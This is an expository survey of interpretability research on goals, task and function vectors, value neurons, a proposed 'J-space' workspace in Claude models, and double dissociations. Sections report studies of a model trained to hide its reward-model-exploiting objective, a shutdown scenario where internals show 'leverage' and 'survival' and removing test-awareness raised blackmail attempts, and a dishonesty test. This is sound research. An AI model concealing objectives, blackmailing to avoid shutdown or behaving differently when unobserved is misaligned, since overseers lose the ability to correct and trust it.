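*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) looked for an editable goal in a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards many different achievements. Probes could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes given only the game itself did just as well. Steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

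Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent, each on a single reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches, then transplanted the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. Repeated training on the same reward changed many of the same weights, and transplanting the weights for two rewards together usually made the agent pursue both. The researcher interprets these as sets of weights tied to specific goals, much like shards, and sees no sign of a common search process that could serve any goal. This interpretation is uncertain because the extra training may have added the tendency to kill cows rather than revealed where the original agent stored it.

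### Turning examples into a task

A prompt can set a language model a new task at any moment. The prompt may consist only of examples, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", which the model should complete with "slow". Studies have found that the model condenses such examples into a vector that researchers can move to another prompt.

Hendel and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), take the task vector from the residual stream. They run the model on the examples, save the activation at the last arrow, and insert it into a prompt that contains a new word but no examples. The model had not seen the new word when it produced the vector, so the vector has to represent the task independently of that word. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if inserting it works about as well as giving the model examples, and better than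 giving it none.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build a similar vector from attention heads:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and run the model again.
3. In this second run, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
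4. Repeat this for every head, average the results over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task to get its function vector.

If the shuffled prompt gives "slow" a probability of 0.05 and replacing a head's output raises it to 0.15, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.10. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. In GPT-J, these heads were mostly in the early and middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples.

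The researchers then added the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | No examples (%) | With the vector (%) | Shuffled examples (%) | With the vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
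| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These tests used only words the model had answered correctly after ten proper examples, so the scores measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Adding the average residual stream instead of the selected heads' outputs raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5 per cent. Function vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow rather than supply the answer themselves.

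The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x, it gave the opposite in 2.4 per cent of cases without the vector and 52.7 per cent with it. The vector can therefore override a conflicting prompt, which is better evidence of control than supplying a task that the prompt leaves open. This may not hold for all tasks, since none of the heads that Quirke tested in arithmetic problems cleanly transferred an operation.

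It is less clear what the vectors contain. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector often encodes possible answer words, but that this information alone could not reproduce the vector's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted mixture of the examples before it. If so, it would resemble a single blended example more than an abstract rule.

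The vectors also seem to be active only briefly. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), both kinds of vector tended to work only if the researchers extracted them at the colon before each answer in the prompt. In Gemma 3 models, the study could not make function vectors work without examples. Even where function vectors work, they may not cover tasks set by an instruction, because those tasks depend on partly different heads, according to Nam and colleagues' results.

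### Setting a task by switching heads off

Researchers can also set a task by switching off selected attention heads. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, used this method to make language models perform specific tasks with no instruction in the prompt, no change to the weights and nothing added to the activations. Switching off heads that a task did not need could improve performance on it.

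*AHAMask* (2025) applied this method to audio models that can perform several tasks on the same recording, such as transcribing the speech or identifying the speaker. The switches work like Nam and colleagues' gates, except that each is either fully open or fully closed. Training sets the switches using recordings paired with the desired text, but no instructions. Models with 3 to 15 billion parameters have only a few thousand heads, so the mask is a very compact description of the task.

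Since the weights stay the same, the model must already have the abilities that the mask elicits. But the mask is trained, and there are so many possible combinations of switches that training may find one that produces the task without resembling anything that happens when a user asks for it. Researchers would need to show that an ordinary instruction also reduces the contribution of the heads that the mask switches off. Without that evidence, head masking shows that a pattern of active heads can select a task, but not that the model stores its tasks as such patterns.

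### When a task becomes a goal

A function vector for opposites makes a model apply one procedure to the next word. A goal should persist over many steps and lead to different actions in different circumstances. Someone who wants to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed, but someone following memorised directions may get stuck. Tests of function vectors stop after a few words, so they cannot distinguish a system that has a goal from one that follows a procedure.

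Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have something closer to a goal. They first trained it on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias described in the documents was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models rather than separate trained habits.

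Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. Some features were active both in the model's conversations and on documents about reward-model biases, which gave auditors a clue to the objective. However, these features are only correlational evidence of a stored goal. They show that the model represented information about the biases, which it would need in order to exploit them, but the same features might be active in a model that had this information but did not exploit the biases. A stronger test would replace the features with ones for another evaluator's preferences and see whether the model began to satisfy those preferences instead, including in ways that never came up in its training.

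Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues described in *Persona Vectors* (2025), represent traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Each vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it is told to show the trait and when it is told to avoid it. Steering the model along this vector makes the trait stronger or weaker. Measuring the activations along the same vector just before an answer also helps to predict how strongly the trait will appear in it.

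This is good evidence that a direction can control a style or disposition, but a style does not determine what a model is trying to achieve. A flattering model can help one user write a business plan and another abandon one. Malice comes closer to a goal because it implies wanting to cause harm, but a model steered to write like a villain may do so one sentence at a time, without aiming at any outcome. The experiments measured the trait in the model's answers, so they did not test whether steering makes the model pursue a goal over a long task and despite obstacles.

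### Neurons that track expected success

A system that chooses between plans by their results needs an estimate of how good those results will be. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates in models solving mathematics problems. They define the value V of a partial solution as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues. If it would succeed in 70 of 100 continuations, V is 0.7.

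They trained a probe to predict success from the residual stream and then discarded the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight. Fewer than 1 per cent of the stream's coordinates were enough to predict success about as well as all of them. Xu and colleagues call these coordinates value neurons. They also identified "dopamine neurons", which track the change in expected success after each paragraph:

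δ = γ × V(after) − V(before),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 1 and a paragraph raises V from 0.4 to 0.9, δ is 0.5. In the examples they show, the activity of one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a logical error.

To test whether a model uses the value neurons, the researchers set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in four early layers of a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by an average of 54.9 percentage points. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero lowered it by 0.6 points. In layer 2, the researchers also compared reasoning with recall of facts.

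| Test | Type | Normal accuracy (%) | Without value neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

This is a single dissociation, and it may reflect a difference in how easily the two kinds of task are disrupted. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of words, and one early mistake can ruin it, whereas a factual answer may need only a name. Xu and colleagues describe their causal evidence as preliminary. They warn that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. If so, setting them to zero could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to value. They also have not established how much the selection of neurons would change if they trained the probe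 on different solutions.

Even if the neurons represent expected success, they may not represent a goal. The researchers defined success as a correct answer and trained the probe to predict it, so the neurons might track how difficult a question is or how confident the model should be. A weather forecaster can estimate the chance of rain without wanting it to rain. If a model uses these neurons to choose between plans, raising their activity on one of two equally good lines of reasoning should make the model more likely to continue with that line. If they only track confidence, the same change might make the model sound surer of its answer without affecting which line it follows.

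## The search for a general control system in language models

Each component described so far does one kind of job, such as refusing a request or applying the task shown in a prompt. People also seem to have a more general system, which neuroscientists call the "multiple demand" network. It is a set of regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active when almost any task gets harder. If a language model had a similar system, researchers could look for many kinds of plans and goals in one place. Damage to it should impair many demanding tasks but spare routine language. To count as a control system, it would also have to direct other processing, because many tasks could use the same store of information without being controlled by it.

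### Localisers borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the language regions of a person's brain by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of non-words. This kind of comparison is called a localiser. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied it to 18 language models and identified the units that responded most selectively to sentences. Ablating these units severely impaired the models on language tests, while ablating random units did not.

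The researchers then tried localisers for the multiple demand network, which compare hard problems with easy ones, and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Some models had specialised units for reasoning or social inference, but the results differed substantially between models, so they only weakly support a shared control system. A contrast between hard and easy arithmetic could also select units that just respond to large numbers. A more convincing test would select units with arithmetic and then check whether ablating them impairs performance on an unrelated demanding task, such as planning a route.

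### Attention heads sorted by function

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that serve eight functions, including retrieving information from a text, recalling knowledge, calculating, reasoning logically and making decisions. They had GPT-4o split 750 questions into simpler steps and label each step with one function. After human annotators checked the results, 570 questions and 3,402 steps remained.

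The researchers recorded every head's output while a model answered each step, then trained a classifier to predict the step's function from these outputs. They scored head j for function c as

I = E[(∂y/∂x) × x],

where x is the head's output and y is the classifier's score for that function. A head ranks highly if its output contributes a lot to the classifier's decision. This is still a kind of probe, so a head that responds to digits could score highly for calculation without helping the model to calculate.

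The researchers tested whether the models use the heads by masking them, which reduces a head's output almost to zero, and measuring how many answers stayed close to the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the decision-making heads left 5 per cent of answers on decision steps unaffected, compared with 91 per cent for the same number of random heads. Most results in the six models followed this pattern, but some did not. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking random heads affected more calculation answers than masking the calculation heads did. In Qwen3-8B, masking random heads left only 20 per cent of logic answers unaffected, slightly fewer than masking the logic heads did.

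They also masked the heads for one function while testing another. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original.

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation. Llama-3.1-8B does not by this measure, because masking its retrieval heads affected recall even more than masking its recall heads did. (A second measure, which scores how similar the answers are, does separate the two functions in Llama.)

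These experiments mainly tested for separate functions, but two results could hint at a shared mechanism. The classifier ranked heads similarly for logic, inference and decision-making. And when Ma and colleagues masked Llama's retrieval heads throughout a chain of steps, its accuracy on the later calculation, inference, logic and decision steps fell to zero. However, the model received its own earlier answers as input to the later steps, so retrieving the wrong number would ruin a later calculation even if that calculation didn't use the retrieval heads.

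### The Jacobian lens

Another approach is to look for a format in which many parts of a model share information. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for activations that make the model more likely to say particular words. They were testing an idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. According to the theory, people can report this information and reason with it, while most other processing is automatic.

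Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)].

J is a matrix with one version for each layer. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

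where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words. If the researchers left out J, they would have an older method called the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it were the last and works less well in earlier layers.

Averaging removes effects that occur only in certain contexts. Suppose a small change along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.5 in another. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not associate that direction with "spider". A direction that raises the score by 0.2 in both prompts has an average effect of 0.2.

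The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, v. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a mixture of enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few at a time:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25.

An algorithm chooses the directions and coefficients that best approximate h. The J-space is the set of activations that such sparse mixtures can produce, and the part of h that the mixture does not reproduce lies outside it. With layers numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last), the lens's output is mostly unreadable before about layer 38 and mostly shows the next token after about layer 92. The experiments concentrate on the layers in between.

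The researchers test what a word in the J-space does by swapping it for another. They measure how much of each word's direction the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5).

### One representation, many uses

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". On 50 questions that similarly had an unstated intermediate step, a swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

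The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model used that word to work out the answer.

The researchers next derived a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of each direction's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping just that part changed 61 per cent of answers as expected, while swapping the remainder changed 28 per cent. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space activations at their normal values, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept there. For this kind of reasoning, most of the effect therefore came from the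 small part in the J-space.

A general system should also make the same information available to different tasks. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. It failed most often when the original word was only weakly active, perhaps because the model represents some concepts in a form that the lens does not capture.

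Two examples come closer to control. In one, the model had chosen A, was told that the result had made it happy or sad, and then had to choose A or B. The lens showed words for a strategy rather than a fact, such as "repeat" after a good result and "switch" after a bad one. Swapping these words between the two prompts reversed the choice in both.

The other example concerns latent planning. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line had begun. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence that the planned rhyme affects earlier words, although this evidence comes from a single couplet.

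### Routine and flexible uses of the same information

These swaps would reveal little about control if the J-space held everything a model uses, so the researchers compared tasks that need the same information for different purposes. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations over the question. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect a French sentence inserted into it. The results were similar in eight passages.

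Another experiment used the number of characters in a line, which Claude must track to break lines at the right width. The lens showed no numbers while the model was continuing the text, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks. The model can evidently use the count without the J-space, and it brings the count into the J-space when a question requires it.

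These comparisons are more informative than simply contrasting hard and easy tasks, because the passage and the relevant information stay the same. They also show why monitoring the J-space could miss some behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic through practice and no longer pass through the J-space.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

For a broader test, the researchers ablated the J-space during many tasks. At each token position, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions from the residual stream across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy ablations covered different ranges of layers.

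Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero. In ordinary text, the model's next-token predictions usually changed much less. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. The table summarises the results for 14 tasks.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
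| Little or none, even under heavy ablation | multiple-choice knowledge questions, choosing the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Score fell well below that of normal Haiku 4.5 | two-step questions, analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
| Depended on how the model answered | school mathematics, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly |

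The mathematics result fits the idea of a workspace especially well. A model that writes "12 shells" can read the number back from the text, so it has less need to keep it in its activations. Because the result compares two ways of answering the same problems, the difficulty of the problems is a less likely explanation.

The rest of the table has another possible interpretation. In most of the spared tasks, the model chooses from a few possible answers or copies one from the prompt, while most of the impaired tasks require it to produce new content. Performance fell on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, though both can depend on recalling a single fact. The ablation may therefore have damaged the model's ability to generate words it has not been given, as well as its reasoning. The ablation spares the likely next tokens, which protects the word the model is about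 to write but not one it is preparing for later in a sentence.

The researchers included a control that removed random directions, but in the main comparison it covered only the medium range of layers. The battery also shows only a single dissociation, so the impaired tasks may just be more fragile than the others.

The J-space also affects how Claude describes experience, so its role extends beyond reasoning and the control of difficult tasks. A lighter ablation made Claude's descriptions of its own experience more detached and mechanical, while control perturbations of the same size had little effect. The ablation also made Claude describe other people's experiences more like a log of events.

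### Controlling what enters the J-space

People can choose to keep something in mind while doing something else. To look for a similar ability, the researchers asked Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The lens showed "orange" in the middle of "crookedly". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

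Instructions to ignore a concept worked only partly. The ignored concept appeared less often than one the model was told to concentrate on, but more often than with no instruction, where it almost never appeared. The researchers compare this to people who think of a white bear because they were told not to.

A simpler explanation is that an instruction to ignore citrus fruits has to mention them, and mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. Since "ignore" produced much less activity than "concentrate", it may have suppressed some of the activity caused by the mention. Much of the apparent success of "concentrate" could also come from the mention alone. The mental arithmetic is better evidence of control, because neither "nine" nor "seven" is in the instruction.

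The model may also detect when it fails to suppress a thought. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told it not to think about each of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent. Before Anthropic trained the model as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept. The researchers have not shown that the failure itself causes these words to appear, and the instruction not to think about something might be enough.

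A shared system might also have limited capacity, so that one demanding task interferes with another. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but many of them represent aspects of the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. Claude could keep two concepts active together, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept in mind.

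Something in the model also seems to select between two competing interpretations. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. The activations changed gradually in the early layers, but from about layer 38 they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The abrupt switch appeared in the full activations as well as in the J-space, so the lens cannot have created it.

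### Intentions in the J-space

The most important question for AI safety is whether the J-space contains goals and reasons that the model does not express. One test put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned from emails that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

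With about 30 directions for words of the second kind removed, the model said it was being tested in 3 per cent of responses, down from 71 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Recognising the test seems to have helped prevent blackmail, though the model still declined in most runs. In a published commentary on the study, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the ablation may have worked simply by stopping the model from writing that it was in a test, which would affect what it wrote next.

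The researchers also examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a model without the hidden objective. Like the features that helped the auditors in Marks and colleagues' study, these words are only correlational evidence that the model stores a goal.

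A different training experiment provides causal evidence. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked. They tested it without interruptions, on tasks in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and the model had to write a progress report. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the most dishonest. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but did not affect the original model's score. On a second test of deception, a similar ablation reversed only part of the improvement. The training evidently changed behaviour partly through directions for words that the model did not need to say.

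### A workspace without a known controller

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the study a landmark in consciousness research. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind it, and Anthropic invited them to comment. But they describe important differences between language models and the brain. Their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. A model also lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain, although its successive layers, and the text it writes and rereads, may partly take their place.

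In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence strong that some representations are unusually accessible, but they are not convinced that these representations belong to one system with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. For example, words useful for arithmetic and words useful for stories might become accessible through separate mechanisms. They also point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on the output, so the broad influence of these directions inside the model is less surprising than it looks.

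The best evidence for shared machinery comes from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that copy J-lens directions between token positions strongly and accurately, and selected the top 1 per cent in the middle layers. Ablating these heads removed a third of the 25 highest-ranked words in the most affected layers, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 14 per cent. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when random heads were ablated.

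In another test, the researchers inserted a word's direction while the model read a message, then asked whether it had noticed an injected thought. Ablating the selected heads lowered the rate at which the model reported the word from 54 to 9 per cent, while ablating random heads did not. The selected heads appear to carry J-space information to where the model uses it. But Butlin and colleagues note that the heads were selected by average score, so each could be handling only part of the J-space.

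Carrying information is also different from controlling how it is used. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. The line-length experiment shows that a question can bring a number into it, and the mechanism responsible would be a better candidate for an executive system than the J-space itself. The evidence so far supports a shared store of information that flexible tasks depend on. What controls that store is unknown, and there may be many separate controllers.

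The lens gives an incomplete description even of that store. It has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists active concepts without showing how they relate, so it could give much the same list for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. It can still be important, since a small part of the activations had most of the effect in the two-step questions, but a control signal that corresponds to no word could lie outside it.

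Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate the results in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports that the core claims held up, and that some experiments on multilingual prompts and on reporting a chosen word worked. But the rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, and in two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word. He suggests that the questions may have been too easy, the model may have been less capable, or his team may have made mistakes. The rhyme failure also fits earlier evidence that Qwen models seldom plan a whole line of verse. The J-space may therefore exist in many models without supporting the same abilities in all of them.

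### Holding back an obvious answer

Psychologists often test control with the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, so the person has to hold back the wrong answer. A language model could fail a version of this task because it does not represent the instruction, represents it without using it, or cannot overcome the habitual response. Its errors alone would not show which of these had happened, or where in the network.

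Dehaene and Naccache proposed a related test that can be combined with ablation. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was then told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" in the later layers of the J-space, Claude became less likely to say "France" under either instruction. When they removed it in the earlier layers, Claude could still name France when asked, but it said "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country.

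Ablating the direction that represents France made the unwanted response more frequent, which meets the test for inhibition. The result also separates avoiding a word from saying it. Dehaene and Naccache compare it to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses habitual responses. But a model may need to represent the forbidden answer to avoid it. Someone told not to mention a colleague's divorce has to remember the divorce, but that memory is not what makes them keep quiet. The experiment therefore locates information that inhibition needs at a particular depth in the model, but does not show which components use it to block the word.

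## When several functions share the same components

Claude seems to need its representation of France both to name the country and to avoid naming it. If one component serves two functions, ablating it can't remove just one of them, and calling it the location of either is misleading. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing smaller components, but networks can also pack features so closely that even the directions representing them overlap.

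### More features than dimensions

In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another. If they only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fits grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses such directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to represent five artificial features with two numbers.

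The result depended on the features' sparsity, meaning how often each one was absent. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

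Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, even if the features stored there are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can filter out small false readings, which rarely add up because sparse features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks, but superposition would explain why so many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things.

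Interference also complicates ablation. Suppose a network with two neurons represents planning along (1, 0) and fluency along (0.5, 0.866). When it writes fluently without planning, its activation is (0.5, 0.866), and the reading along the fluency direction is 0.5² + 0.866² = 1. Ablating the planning direction subtracts everything along (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.866) and lowers the fluency reading to 0.866² = 0.75, even though there was no plan to remove. A researcher who saw the writing get worse might wrongly conclude that fluency depends on planning.

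Ablating one direction lowers the reading of a feature along another from 1 to 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. For random directions in a residual stream 4,000 numbers wide, c² averages 1/4,000, so the loss is negligible. A clean ablation is therefore still possible despite superposition. The loss is serious mainly for features whose directions are close together. Directions for different kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, for which the formula gives a loss of 16 to 36 per cent.

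With only two features, a careful researcher could avoid the damage. Any activation is then a unique mixture of planning and fluency, so it is possible to work out how much planning it contains and subtract only that. A third feature makes this impossible. If humour lies along (−0.5, 0.866), then planning and humour together give

(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866),

which is exactly the activation for fluency alone. No probe or ablation at that point in the network can tell the two cases apart. If features are sparse, one active feature is a likelier explanation than two, and sparse autoencoders rely on the same assumption. It will sometimes be wrong.

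### Damage that spreads

Comparing a damaged system with an intact one is most informative if the undamaged parts keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably wrong for brains. Under this assumption, a patient's mind is a normal mind with a piece missing, so whatever the patient can no longer do shows what the piece was for. Farah traces the assumption to the belief that the mind consists of modules that need little information from one another. If the parts interact constantly, damage to one can change what the others do.

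She compared the conclusions that follow with and without the assumption for three selective impairments: in knowledge of living things, in disengaging visual attention, and in consciously recognizing faces. In all three, she found the account without the assumption more plausible. A patient who no longer knows much about animals, for example, need not have lost a store of knowledge devoted to living things.

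Self-repair violates the locality assumption in language models, since later components behave differently when an earlier one is removed. *Local Representations without the Locality Assumption* (1994), a commentary on Farah's article, argues that one can reject the assumption without accepting that representations are distributed. A function could still belong to a single component even if removing that component changed how the others behaved.

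### Double dissociations without modules

Many neuropsychologists have treated a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules. The two-neuron network shows how this inference can go wrong. The table gives the reading for each feature when only that feature is active.

| Neuron set to zero | Planning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 |

Losing the first neuron mainly harms planning, and losing the second harms only fluency. Someone who saw these results might call the first the planning neuron and the second the fluency neuron, although fluency uses both.

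Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found crossed deficits in a network that pronounced words by way of their meaning. Roll and colleagues cite this same network, which dates from 1993. Two patients motivated the work. One could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while the other could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Bullinaria (2005) describes the model in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Its 32 letter units connected through 10 hidden units to 98 units for aspects of meaning, and another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units to correct their errors. After training on 40 words, the network had no part reserved for abstract or concrete words.

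Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this to concrete words having more aspects of meaning, which let the network rely more on feedback between meaning units and less on the direct route from the letters. The network used both routes for both kinds of word, but to different degrees.

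Lesions of the same kind and size did not always have the same effect. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, note that random damage to either route in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no hidden units, only letter units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained ten copies on 80 words and made ten versions of each, for a total of 100 simulated patients, then removed 10 to 80 per cent of one set of connections at random.

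Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually impaired abstract words more than concrete words, but at every level of damage some simulated patients showed the reverse. Damage to a single set of connections can therefore produce crossed deficits. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired concrete words almost exclusively, which shows that the network had developed some division of labour.

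Some of these crossed deficits may be due mostly to chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism and argue that they came from the two tails of a bell curve. If a researcher makes 100 random lesions, a few will hurt one task unusually badly and a few others will hurt the other task unusually badly. If the researcher reports only one lesion from each tail, the pair will look like evidence of two mechanisms. A researcher who ablates many sets of attention heads and reports the two most contrasting results runs the same risk.

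Bullinaria objects that such results often come from networks that are too small. In a small network, one unit can contribute so much to an output that it is almost a module. In larger networks, he and a colleague found that the double dissociations became single ones, in which damage impaired exceptions to a rule more than regular cases. Avoiding the problem required tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needed. He does not think Plaut's main result conflicts with this, because the two routes contributed differently to the two kinds of word. He sees the remaining dispute as being about whether to call the routes modules.

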